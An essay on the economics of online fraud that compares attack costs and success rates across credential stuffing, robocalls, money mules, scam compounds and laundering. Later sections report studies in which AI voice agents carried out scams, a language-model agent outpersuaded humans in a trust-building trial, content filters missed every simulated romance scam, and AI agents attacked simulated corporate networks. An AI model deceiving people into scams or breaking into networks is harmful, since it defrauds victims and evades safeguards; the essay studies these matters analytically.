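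Verizon's 2026 report covers successful breaches of organisations, but it doesn't separate credential stuffing from other uses of stolen logins. Credential abuse was the first step in 13% of breaches, down from 22% a year earlier. Part of the fall comes from moving some cases to a new category, and by the old method the figure would have been 16%. Attackers used stolen logins at some stage in 39% of breaches, a larger share than for software flaws.

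Thomas, Pullman and colleagues measured how many ordinary logins are open to stuffing. They released a Chrome extension that compared each login with more than 4 billion leaked username and password pairs, using encryption so that Google didn't learn the password. In four weeks in early 2019, nearly 670,000 people installed it and logged in 21 million times. About 1.5% of the logins used a leaked pair. The rate for the general public is probably higher, because people who install a security extension are likely to be more careful. The extension also counted a leaked password only the first time someone used it on a site but counted safe logins every time, which lowered the measured rate.

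The rate varied widely by type of site, from 0.2% for government sites and 0.3% for financial sites to 3.6% for adult sites and 6.3% for entertainment sites, which include video streaming. Going by these rates alone, a stolen bank login would have to be worth about 20 times as much as a streaming login to give an attacker the same return. People seem to use better passwords for accounts they care about, though banks may also have forced customers to change leaked ones.

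Password reuse remains common in newer data. On computers infected with password-stealing malware, Langlois found that only 49% of the typical user's saved passwords were distinct. According to a summary of Verizon's 2026 data by Descope, which sells login software, about 4% of accounts in the median organisation had a password that was already in a leak, but the share was 30% or more in roughly one organisation in ten.

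### Who pays for a reused password

Weak protection at one site raises losses at others, and a warning that gets people to change a leaked password lowers those losses. Reusing a password also imposes an externality when the account gives access to other people's data, as happened at the genetic testing company 23andMe.

Between April and September 2023, a hacker used passwords from unrelated breaches to get into about 14,600 23andMe accounts. Customers could use the site to find genetic relatives, so each account also showed information about other people, who could be exposed even if their own passwords were unique. *ICO fines 23andMe £2.3 million* (2025), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, puts the number of people exposed at around 10 million, or nearly 700 for each hacked account.

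ITPro's *23andMe 'failed to take basic steps' to safeguard customer data* reports that 23andMe told customers they had "negligently recycled" their logins. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, held the company responsible and fined it £2.31 million, or about £15 for each of the 155,592 UK residents affected (*23andMe fined £2.31 million for failing to protect UK users’ genetic data*, 2025). The ICO's *23andMe penalty notice* lists earlier stuffing attacks on the company in 2019 and 2020, so it had warning of the danger. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2025) thinks the 2023 attack was probably a major factor in the company's bankruptcy.

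So passwords stolen from other companies caused losses for 23andMe and its customers. Making those companies pay would be difficult, because the same password may appear in several leaks and nobody can tell which one the hacker used. Google also took on work caused by other companies' breaches when it made users in the 2017 study choose new passwords if the stolen ones still worked. That protected their Google accounts, but the old password would still open any other account where they had used it.

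### Making attempts fail

A site can make each login attempt take more time or effort, for example by making people solve a puzzle. Judging by the profit table, lowering the success rate usually seems more effective.

Leaked-password checks get people to replace passwords that attackers already have. In the experiment by Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, users changed the password after 26% of the warnings and explicitly ignored another 26%. Of the new passwords, 94% were at least as strong as the old ones. If a quarter of the working passwords on a list stopped working, the attacker with a 0.069% success rate would make about $4,900 instead of $6,700. Attempts would have to become ten times as expensive to reduce the attacker's earnings by the same amount.

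At Google's price per check, each changed password cost about five cents, not counting users' time or development costs. Later changes would probably cost more, because the first month's warnings dealt with reuse that had built up over years. The extension worked on any site, which helps with small sites that can't afford much security. Only 6% of sites with at least 10,000 logins in the data had a warning rate above 3%, compared with 15% of less popular sites.

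Attackers can respond by trying slight variations on a leaked password. *Might I Get Pwned* describes a service that also warns people whose password is similar to a leaked one. In simulations, the service made attacks with ten such guesses 81% less effective. Sites could also work together to detect attacks, and *Detecting Stuffing of a User's Credentials at Her Own Accounts* (2020) proposes a way for them to compare suspicious logins without revealing anyone's password. Failed logins to one person's accounts at ten sites within an hour would be hard to explain innocently, even though a single failure means little.

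If a site requires a second factor, such as a code from a phone, a leaked password is not enough to log in. If this stops 99% of otherwise successful attempts, the attacker's profit of $6,700 turns into a loss of $131. The 99% is hypothetical and assumes that the site requires a second factor from everyone. If the second factor is optional, the people who turn it on are probably those who were least likely to reuse a password, so it may protect half the accounts but prevent far fewer than half the takeovers.

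The Google data give some indirect evidence of how much it helps to require more proof of identity than a password. Accounts with a leaked password were about 40 times less likely to be taken over than accounts with a phished one, even though the attacker had a correct password in both cases. Google's additional checks probably explain much of the difference, but phishers may also have used what they stole sooner.

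Passkeys go further by replacing the password with a cryptographic key that stays on the user's devices, so there is no password to leak or reuse. Descope cites an estimate of 5 billion passkeys in use, which measures adoption, not takeovers prevented. It also reports that 57% of organisations with passkeys still mainly rely on passwords or other methods open to phishing. If a customer has a passkey but the site still accepts the old password, a stuffing attack works as well as before.

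### Stolen sessions

After someone logs in, the site gives their browser a session token, usually stored in a cookie, so they don't have to log in again on every page. An attacker who copies the token can often use the account without a password or a second factor. Infostealer malware collects these cookies along with saved passwords.

Second factors make stealing sessions more attractive. In the example with a 0.069% success rate, stuffing costs the attacker 29 cents per account broken into. With a second factor that stops 99% of the successes, it costs $29, so buying a stolen session for around $10 is cheaper. However, sessions expire, while a leaked password may work for years. This may be why 65% of the stolen logins that ASIS International describes were for sale within a day.

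Infostealers can also find work logins on people's home computers, and these logins can be worth much more. Verizon found that brokers who sell access to company networks asked about $700 for an ordinary user's access and $1,300 for an administrator's. IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) reports that attackers inside a system consistently steal more logins and hijack sessions. In 2025, infostealers exposed over 300,000 ChatGPT logins, and the old conversations in those accounts may contain confidential work.

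It's harder to show how often infostealers lead to serious attacks. Verizon reports that 73% of ransomware victims had an infostealer infection or another leak of logins within the year, and that half of those had one in the 95 days before the attack. But small organisations in the same data had a median of seven such leaks a year, or one every 52 days. At that rate, most of them would have had a leak in any 95-day period, whether or not an attack followed. Some of the leaks surely let attackers in, but the timing alone can't show how many.

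## Raising the price of an attempt: robocalls

Blocking login attempts usually stops more credential stuffing than making them more expensive. Phone companies and regulators have tried both approaches against robocalls.

### How cheap calls became

In the early 1990s, an American long-distance call cost well over ten cents a minute. Internet telephony has cut the wholesale price to a fraction of a cent. *Who's Calling?* (Prasad, Bouma-Sims and colleagues, 2020) points out that carriers also don't bill for calls that fail to connect. If one call in five connects and lasts half a minute, then even at a full cent a minute the average attempt costs a tenth of a cent, or $1,000 per million attempts.

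Prasad and colleagues monitored up to 66,606 unused phone lines for 11 months, mostly in 2019. They never published the phone numbers, but the lines received 1.48 million unsolicited calls, an average of one per line every 8.42 days. Weekly call volume stayed steady. Their system answered and recorded some of the calls, and almost half of these recordings lasted less than a second. Some callers may have been checking which numbers were live.

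For *Robocalls* (2026), Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues ran a similar experiment from June 2025 to February 2026, with about 12,000 American numbers and 102,000 elsewhere. The American numbers received an average of 693 calls each and the others about four. The American average is nearly three calls a day, about twenty times the rate in the earlier study, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the studies used different sets of numbers and the earlier one left out quick redials. Price may explain part of the gap between American and other numbers, since the receiving network charges for incoming calls in many countries, while American networks have largely stopped doing so. But scammers would probably find a large, rich, English-speaking country attractive anyway.

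### Scams, sales calls and reminders

Most national counts of robocalls come from YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2022) quotes YouMail's estimates of 47.8 billion robocalls in 2018, 58.5 billion in 2019 and 45.9 billion in 2020. According to Telecompetitor, the total was 52.5 billion in 2025 and has stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years.

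Many robocalls are legal and welcome, such as appointment reminders and school closure notices. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that 2.13 billion of the 4.35 billion robocalls in July 2026 were telemarketing or suspected scams. That is below the 2025 average of 2.56 billion a month reported in *Still getting robocalls?* (Keane, 2025) and about the same as the 2024 average of 2.14 billion. Scams are harder to separate from sales calls, but in 2022 NCLC conservatively estimated 1.4 billion scam robocalls a month.

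Robocall complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fell from 3.4 million in the 2021 fiscal year to 1.1 million in 2024, then rose to 1.6 million in 2025, according to the agency's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025). The total number of robocalls hardly changed over that period. Perhaps the most annoying calls became rarer for a while, or people got tired of complaining.

### Signing calls

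Caller ID is easy to fake because the phone network was built for a small number of carriers that trusted each other. Since June 2021 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has required American phone companies to use a call-signing system called STIR/SHAKEN. The company that puts a call onto the network attaches a digital signature and a grade. An A means the company knows who the customer is and that the customer has the right to use the number. A B means it knows only who the customer is, and a C means it knows neither. The company at the other end checks the signature and can use the grade to help decide whether to block the call or label it suspicious.

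Signing a call only identifies the caller, or at least the company that let the call onto the phone network. It adds almost nothing to the cost of an attempt, and it lowers the success rate only if someone acts on the information.

The system still has large gaps. It works only on internet-based networks, so a call that passes through older equipment loses its signature. In August 2026, 54.8% of calls arrived signed, the highest share so far, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus, which sells signing software, identified 1.6% of A-grade calls as robocalls, compared with 7.8% of C-grade calls. An A is therefore some evidence that a call isn't a robocall, but it is by far the most common grade, and about two in five of the graded robocalls had one. The ten companies with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed.

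A robocall's A-level attestation can be accurate. NCLC (2026) points out that callers can rent numbers for a short time, which gives them a real right to use those numbers.

Altwlkany and colleagues conclude that call signing has "frankly, not been effective". Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves (2024) found in *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* that robocallers had adapted to it. Signing seems not to have reduced the number of robocalls, but it could still have made faked numbers less common, which call counts wouldn't measure.

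### Registration, blocking and fines

Phone companies must also register with the FCC and describe how they prevent illegal calls. Other companies may not accept traffic from an unregistered one, so removal from the register cuts a company off. This raises the set-up cost of robocalling, and the added cost per call depends on how many calls a company carries before the FCC removes it. If a new company costs $10,000 to start, that adds a hundredth of a cent per call when it carries 100 million calls before removal, and one cent per call when it carries a million.

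So far, removing violators has been too slow or too rare to reduce the total number of robocalls. *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025) reported that the FCC had shut out 1,400 violators that year while spam robocalls reached a six-year high. The register still listed 10,872 companies in April 2026, according to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), but the document also cites an analysis in which just 25 carriers accounted for 80% of illegal calls. It proposes making every company vet the companies whose calls it accepts, partly to make it more expensive for bad ones to look legitimate. In November 2026 the FCC also voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American numbers (Phillips, *Fed up with robocalls?*, 2026).

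Blocking lowers the success rate. In 2019 phone companies could block a call if it came from an impossible or unassigned number. Only 3.2% of the calls that reached Prasad and colleagues' lines met that test, though companies may have already blocked others. Lists of bad numbers didn't help much either, because the average campaign used 84 different numbers for every 100 calls. A simpler rule can catch more calls. Altwlkany and colleagues report that since November 2025 Italian operators have rejected an average of 7.5 million calls a day that come from abroad but display Italian numbers. It isn't known how many of these would have led to a loss. Because failed calls are free, a blocked caller can also make more attempts, as spammers did when filters improved.

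A fine raises the expected cost of a call. The FTC announced a $1 million penalty against Citizens Disability over tens of millions of illegal calls, or between one and five cents per call. That would be a serious deterrent if every illegal caller had to pay it, but if regulators catch one in a hundred, the expected cost is at most a twentieth of a cent per call. Prasad and colleagues note that tracing a single call can take dozens of hours, and penalties come only after robocallers have made billions of calls. One scam operation in their data impersonated the Social Security Administration for the whole ten months from April 2019 to February 2020.

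Some scammers may have moved to text messages. In FTC data, phone calls had for decades been the most common way for fraudsters to reach people, until texts overtook them in 2022, the year after call signing became compulsory. By 2025 calls ranked third behind texts and email, with 17% of reports, though the median loss was still higher by phone ($1,835) than by text ($1,000). The timing is consistent with call signing pushing scammers to texts, but the rented kits that made phishing by text easy could have caused the same change on their own.

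### Charging for every attempt

None of these measures puts a reliable price on a call, as a fee would. People have proposed such a fee for email since the 1990s. At a thousandth of a cent per email, Storm's owners would have paid $10 per million emails, more than twice what they earned per million from pharmacy spam. Someone who sends 50 emails a day would pay less than 20 cents a year.

For tailored phishing, the fee would have to be much higher. If 10% of recipients click and a click is worth $3.20, as in the middle case of Heiding and colleagues, each email brings in 32 cents and costs about three cents to write. A fee of 29 cents would remove the profit, but anyone who sends 50 emails a day would then pay $14.50 a day. Mail companies would also need a way to bill one another for tiny sums, and owners of hijacked computers would be billed for the spam sent from them.

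Proof-of-work schemes avoid billing by making the sender's computer spend processing time on a puzzle. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to curb spam, and got similar answers for spammers who pay for computing and spammers who steal it from hijacked machines. They then looked at how much email a large internet provider's customers were sending, and found that puzzles this hard would have prevented a significant number of honest senders from carrying on as before. Liu and Camp replied in *Proof of Work can Work* (2006) that senders with a good reputation could get easier puzzles. That would help, but the scheme would then rely mainly on the reputation system, and a spammer who hijacked a reputable sender's computer would get the easy puzzles too.

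CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, require human attention instead. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied businesses that paid people in low-wage countries to solve these puzzles. Customers could buy a thousand solutions for about $1, so a CAPTCHA was in effect a fee of about a tenth of a cent. If an honest visitor's time is worth $20 an hour, spending ten seconds on a CAPTCHA uses more than five cents' worth of it.

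Even so, a small fee can stop attacks that are barely profitable. In the earlier credential stuffing example, the fee would raise the cost of a million attempts from $200 to $1,200. The attacker with a success rate of 0.069% would still make $5,700, but the one with a rate of 0.0069% would go from a $490 profit to a $510 loss.

Attackers no longer need to pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, because AI can do it. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) describes software built on small image-recognition models that solved all of the image puzzles in a widely used Google system. General-purpose language models were not necessarily cheaper than people at first. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues paid about a cent per picture, ten times what people charged in 2010. A small model trained for one kind of puzzle costs far less to run, so the price of solving a puzzle is now close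 to the price of the brief computation it takes. Google's system also relied heavily on a visitor's cookies and browsing history, which attackers have to fake separately.

### What a phone call would have to cost

If s is the share of calls that produce a victim, G the amount taken from each, m the cost of talking to the victim and cashing out, and c the cost of a call, the smallest fee that removes the profit is

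s × (G − m) − c

This leaves out set-up costs, which would make the necessary fee slightly lower.

Americans reported losing $1.1 billion to phone fraud in 2025, and the average victim in the first half of 2026 lost $3,973, according to WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026). Together these figures suggest about 277,000 victims a year, or one for every 110,000 of the roughly 31 billion telemarketing and scam robocalls made annually. The true rate could be several times higher, because many victims never report their losses and many of the calls are only sales pitches. But some victims were called by a person rather than a machine, which would lower the rate.

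Suppose a scammer takes $4,000 from each victim, spends half of it on staff and cashing out, and pays a tenth of a cent per call.

| Calls per victim | Smallest fee that removes the profit | Cost of a million pharmacy reminders | Monthly cost of 100 personal calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 cents | $1,000 | $0.10 |
| 100,000 | 1.9 cents | $19,000 | $1.90 |
| 10,000 | 19.9 cents | $199,000 | $19.90 |

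A fee of about two cents per call would therefore make the average scam unprofitable without bothering most households much. But it would cost the senders of reminders and other wanted robocalls around $400 million a year, equal to over a third of the reported losses from phone fraud, and the most profitable scams would survive. Phone companies could pass the money on to the people who receive the calls, or refund it to the caller when the recipient welcomes the call, so it isn't wasted like the computing time spent on a puzzle. The fee would also have to apply to unanswered calls, or scammers could keep searching for live numbers for free.

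It would also be hard to collect from the companies that matter most, because a phone company that gives scam calls an A would presumably also be willing to under-report how many it carried.

### Calls that can hold a conversation

When someone responds to a traditional robocall, a human scammer has to take over, so labour limits phone scams much as it limits email scams. Ten scammers who each handle six conversations an hour can handle 480 in an eight-hour day. If one call in 500 gets a response, 240,000 calls are enough to keep them busy, and more calls would only produce responses they have no time to handle.

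AI models can now take over the conversation. When OpenAI began selling access to a model for live speech in October 2024, it charged about 6 cents per minute of listening and 24 cents per minute of talking, or 15 cents per minute of a call in which both sides talk equally. By August 2025 it had cut its prices by about two-thirds, bringing the same call to roughly five cents a minute. Long calls cost more per minute, because the model has to process the earlier part of the conversation again. A worker paid $3 an hour also costs five cents a minute, so at those prices software was no cheaper than the cheapest labour, but it could talk to many people at once and cost nothing while waiting.

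If a million calls led to 2,000 ten-minute conversations, the conversations would cost $1,000 at five cents a minute, and the calls would cost another $1,000. Nobody would have to hire and manage the 42 people needed to handle those conversations in a day.

Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents Can Perform Common Scams*, tested whether an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o could carry out the steps of such frauds. The agent succeeded in 36% of attempts, at an average cost of 75 cents per success. The researchers played the victims themselves, so the experiment did not test whether the agent could persuade a stranger.

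There is much less evidence about real scams. In the best-known American case, a political consultant sent thousands of New Hampshire voters a fake message from President Biden in January 2024. The FCC fined him $6 million, and the phone company that had given the calls an A-level attestation paid $1 million. The message was a recording in a cloned voice, so it couldn't answer anyone. Altwlkany and colleagues cite a Dutch news report that scammers are using AI in their calls, at a time when the country's fraud help desk had received nearly 10,000 reports of scam calls. TNS (2026), which sells protection against robocalls, says AI-powered scams are surging. Neither source establishes how often software, rather than a person, does the talking. Given the low price, it would be surprising if scammers weren't trying such software, but nobody seems to have measured how many are.

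A fee per call would still work against scammers who use AI, because it applies to every attempt. At 1.9 cents per call, it would add $19,000 to the $2,000 cost of the million calls and their conversations. The greater danger is that AI makes the calls more successful. If a caller that can answer questions finds one victim in 10,000 calls instead of one in 100,000, the fee needed to deter scammers rises from about two cents to twenty, which honest callers would probably not accept.

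Scam campaigns are also harder to recognise when software converses with each person it calls. Prasad and colleagues sorted their recordings into 2,687 campaigns by matching audio, which worked because producing a different message for every call was too expensive for robocallers in 2019. Conversational software produces different audio on every call, so investigators will have to link calls by other means, such as the phone companies that carried them or the accounts that received the money.

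## Turning access or trust into money

The account that receives stolen money can lead investigators to a criminal. A shortage of such accounts can also limit how much criminals steal. Suppose a gang controls 50 accounts, each of which can pass on $8,100 before the bank freezes it. The gang makes $405,000 whether it has stolen 500 passwords or 500,000, so cheaper passwords hardly help it, while ten more accounts would bring in another $81,000.

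### Money mules

US banks have to refund consumers for almost all of any transfer made with a stolen password, according to *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011). If thieves could easily make such transfers irreversible and untraceable, customers could use the same method to send their savings to another account of their own, claim fraud and collect the refund. Florêncio and Herley infer that banks must be able to reverse any payment that needs only a password.

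The thief therefore needs a money mule, who often believes that passing the money on is a real job. In the paper's example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 and wires $8,100 abroad. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, so the mule loses the $8,100 that the thief gained.

Mules seem to have been much scarcer than passwords. One botnet collected 8,310 banking logins in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed over 150 mules, found that most handled a single transfer. Emptying all those accounts would therefore have taken about 300,000 mules a year and, at $9,000 per account, yielded $2.7 billion. Cisco claimed that stolen logins might outnumber available mules by as much as 10,000 to one. Even if that ratio is a hundred times too high, there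 were still 100 logins for every mule.

In five thefts that Krebs had documented, from businesses and a charity, banks also blocked or reversed about $4 million of $5 million, though these cases are not a representative sample. Florêncio and Herley's evidence from criminal markets is weaker. They cite sellers offering $500 logins for accounts said to hold $10 million, but point out that nobody had seen such a sale go through.

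According to jabenninghoff's *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (2012), Krebs objected that the main victims were small and mid-size businesses, which are liable for such losses. That changes who bears the loss, but a thief who robs a business needs mules too. A bigger problem for the argument is that recruiting a mule is itself a kind of fraud, often based on a fake job offer. Cheaper and more convincing messages could therefore ease the shortage of mules as well as help thieves steal more passwords.

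### The banks behind spam

Spammers who sell pills or software don't need mules, because their customers pay by card. But the shops need a bank that will accept the payments. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) cite their earlier finding that three banks handled payments for the sites advertised in over 95% of the spam they studied. A shop can replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a bank can take weeks. The shop may also lose hundreds of thousands of dollars, because banks commonly hold back 10% of a risky merchant's income for three to six months.

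In 2011 Visa tightened its rules, and brand owners began to complain about particular shops. A brand owner makes a test purchase for a few tens of dollars to find out which bank a shop uses, then reports it to the card network, which can fine the bank. In nearly all cases, the shop stopped using its account at that bank within 30 days.

McCoy and colleagues placed 429 successful orders with 40 businesses over about two years. Whenever a business stopped using a payment account, they recorded what happened to their next order.

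| Next order | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Paid through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further successful order | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

After a complaint, most businesses moved to another bank. Only the software sellers seem to have stopped taking orders more often, and that figure rests on 6 accounts out of 16. But the table includes only accounts that had already gone out of use, so it understates the effect of complaints that closed an account. The sellers' own statements are better evidence. One announced that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a forum member reported soon afterwards that all the programmes selling counterfeit software had closed. One large software company had pursued every seller and each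 new account they opened. Two sellers kept their banks by dropping that company's products.

The pharmacies, which faced less thorough action, adapted. In 2010 they labelled about 90% of their card transactions correctly as drug sales. By mid-2012 they were disguising close to 70% as something else, such as groceries. Some also demanded identity documents to keep out test buyers, which put off real customers too. A marketer for one pharmacy complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes payment companies that later built systems to filter out test purchases.

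### When victims send the money themselves

Some of the software sellers tried and failed to switch to Bitcoin in 2012. Cryptocurrency has since become an important way for fraudsters to collect money, particularly in romance-baiting, where a scammer befriends someone online for weeks or months and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment.

In Florêncio and Herley's account, the thief needs a mule because the victim can disown a transfer made with a stolen password. Someone who approves a payment has a much weaker case for disowning it, and a cryptocurrency transfer is hard to reverse, so the victim does the part of the mule's job that was hardest to replace. The scammer still has to launder the money.

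Recent prosecutions suggest that one account can handle far more money this way. SC Media's *2 charged in New York for laundering $43 million from investment scams* (2026) describes an alleged network that used about 140 bank accounts belonging to 45 shell companies, or roughly $307,000 per account. Greig's *Dutch police extradite Chinese national accused of laundering Cambodian investment scam funds* (2026) reports that scammers sent at least $36.9 million through a single bank account in the Bahamas and then converted it into cryptocurrency. Moving that much through mules at $9,000 each would have taken 4,100 of them. Prosecutors tend to pursue large cases, so the typical account probably handles much less.

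Total losses are harder to estimate. A UN report put losses to online scams in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand at $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion in 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *Asian Online Scam Victims Lost Upto $114 Billion In 2025* (2026). The article describes this as at least three times the 2023 estimate of $18 billion to $37 billion, but the low end of the 2025 range is only 2.4 times the high end of the 2023 range.

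The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimated worldwide losses to cryptocurrency scams at $17 billion in 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*). The UN total for one region is at least five times as large, though it isn't limited to cryptocurrency. Chainalysis can count only payments to addresses it has linked to scams, and it later raised its 2024 total from $9.9 billion to $12 billion, as ForkLog notes, so the 2025 figure may be too low. Americans reported $8.6 billion of investment fraud to the FBI in 2025, according to SC Media. That figure involves less guesswork but leaves out unreported losses.

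Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020, and that Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it, according to The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto*. These sums include the proceeds of other crimes, such as hacking. Chainalysis declined to explain its methods in detail to AML Intelligence (2026). Its competitor TRM Labs says the Chinese-language networks processed over $100 billion, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *National security advisory open source reporting on risks posed by digital assets*, but the two companies may be counting different periods or transactions.

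These estimates are too rough to show how much scammers pay for laundering or whether it limits them. But if the estimated growth since 2020 is even roughly right, the capacity to launder money can expand quickly. Asia Times describes some networks that still use large numbers of mules to reach ordinary cryptocurrency exchanges, and others that run their own systems.

Police can raise the price of laundering. In China, where the authorities have arrested thousands of people since 2020, launderers charge up to 60% of the money, the NZ Herald reports. A scammer who loses 60% to launderers needs 2.25 times as many victims to earn the same as one who pays the 10% in Florêncio and Herley's example. That gives scammers a strong reason to look for victims elsewhere, and analysts cited in *China's cyberscam crackdown pushed syndicates to target Americans* (Quaggin, 2026) say the crackdown had this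 effect. The higher price may have protected people in China partly by shifting scams to people abroad.

Closing a single marketplace seems to achieve less. Launderers advertised on Huione Guarantee, a Cambodian platform that held deposits so that they and the scammers could trust each other. Chainalysis reports that they moved to other platforms after the United States imposed sanctions on Huione Guarantee's parent company and Telegram removed some of its channels. Card networks had more success against counterfeit software because its sellers had few banks to choose from. Chainalysis also estimates that Chinese-language networks handle only about 10% of the money from romance-baiting, so even shutting all of them down would leave most of that money untouched.

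### Staffing a scam compound

Persuading people takes a lot of labour. Much of the romance-baiting industry operates from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, and the UN found that workers in the compounds came from at least 80 countries and territories. Some went willingly, and others were victims of trafficking.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* draws on interviews with 145 insiders, conducted between 2022 and 2025. Most were low-level workers who had survived trafficking, but 30 had more senior roles, including managers, money launderers and AI specialists. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff contacted strangers and built trust with them. They asked about things like jobs, families and investment experience, and dropped unpromising people early to save labour. They messaged the rest for weeks or months as an invented character, such as a successful woman in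 the beauty industry. Once a victim trusted the character, the worker handed the conversation to senior staff, who got the victim to invest. The remaining 13% included these senior staff, as well as managers, launderers and technicians.

All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that people in their operations used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, improve and draft messages. None described software that handled the whole trust-building stage by itself. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. AI prices have been falling, so this may already have changed.

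The researchers also tested whether a language model could build trust. For a week, 22 volunteers each exchanged messages with a person and an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, believing both were human. On the last day, both partners asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) complied with the agent's request, and 18% (about four) complied with the person's. Volunteers also reported trusting the agent more.

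It's doubtful how far this applies to real scams. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and they recommended a different app from the agent's. Volunteers had to spend at least 15 minutes a day talking to each partner, while a real target can stop replying. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. With so few volunteers, chance could explain the difference in installations unless nearly everyone who installed the human's app also installed the agent's.

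Safeguards on the models may not prevent this use. The researchers ran three companies' content filters on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, and none of the filters correctly identified a scam. The conversations mostly look friendly, and a person asks for money later.

If software took over all the work done by the 87%, a division of 300 could move those people into the remaining jobs and handle nearly eight times as many victims. The actual increase would be smaller, because the syndicates trust only their most skilled people with the final stage. They would also have to launder up to eight times as much money.

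Chainalysis has tried to measure the effect of AI on real scams. It found that operations with payments to AI vendors took an average of $3.2 million, compared with $719,000 for others. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* adds that they made about nine times as many transfers a day, and takes this to mean that AI had removed staffing as a limit. But Investment Executive reports that Chainalysis identified these operations by finding known scammers who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency, and large operations may be more likely to buy such tools. If both groups were active for equally long, those linked to AI earned about half as much per transfer, so the data don't show that AI makes each approach more persuasive.

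### Payments without a persuaded victim

An intruder who can make a company's systems pay out doesn't need to persuade anyone to send money. In November 2026 the Indian government's computer emergency team, CERT-In, warned that attackers using AI had done this at financial firms and at companies that handle payments for others. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that they altered business records or approvals so that the normal payment process sent the money. CERT-In didn't reveal how much they took. Another Indian agency described unauthorised transactions worth tens of millions of rupees (hundreds of thousands of dollars).

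CERT-In reports that AI tools in one campaign cut the time between first access and final impact from days to a few hours. This gives firms less time to notice the intrusion before the money leaves. Once stolen, money sometimes stays in a mule's account for no more than 15 minutes, according to RUSI's *Following the Fraud*, a study of British money mules.

The attackers still need accounts to receive the money, and the warning doesn't explain how they got them. Automation has lowered the cost of the steps before laundering much more clearly than it has lowered the cost of laundering itself.

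| Step | Has automation made it cheaper? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Probably | AI can research a person for a few cents, but there is only indirect evidence that it can tell who will pay |
| Contacting them | Yes | Measured costs of spam and robocalls are a fraction of a cent per attempt |
| Persuading them | Partly | Insiders in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* reported daily use of AI, but said trafficked labour was cheaper than full automation; the trial had only 22 volunteers |
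| Moving the money | In some cases | CERT-In reported faster attacks on payment systems, without costs; in investment scams, the victims make the transfers themselves |
| Laundering it | Not shown | Chainalysis estimates rapid growth in volume, but this doesn't show that the cost fell; launderers in China charge up to 60% |

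## What an intrusion by an AI agent costs

Criminals rarely record the cost of their own labour, but anyone who runs an AI agent pays for computing by the token, a unit of text a few characters long. Researchers can therefore work out how much a single attempt to break into a network costs.

### The price of a run

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI agents by having them attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. In one range, The Last Ones, the attacker starts with access to a weakly defended company network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared closed models, which only their developers can run, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens.

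| Model | Price of a full run | How far it got on average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | About $85 | Furthest of the four |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | About $85 | About as far as GLM-5.2 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $46 | Kept pace with Opus 4.6 to step 11, then stalled |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older |

None of the four typically finished the attack, so even $85 paid for only part of it. Newer closed models did much better. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the whole attack, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

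The price of a run is a poor basis for comparing models that get different distances. AISI also compared prices on short hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28, about 45 times less. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 $6.12. On work that is easy enough for both, then, the open model is much the better buy. (These are the developers' advertised prices, and an attacker who rents computing elsewhere may pay more or less.)

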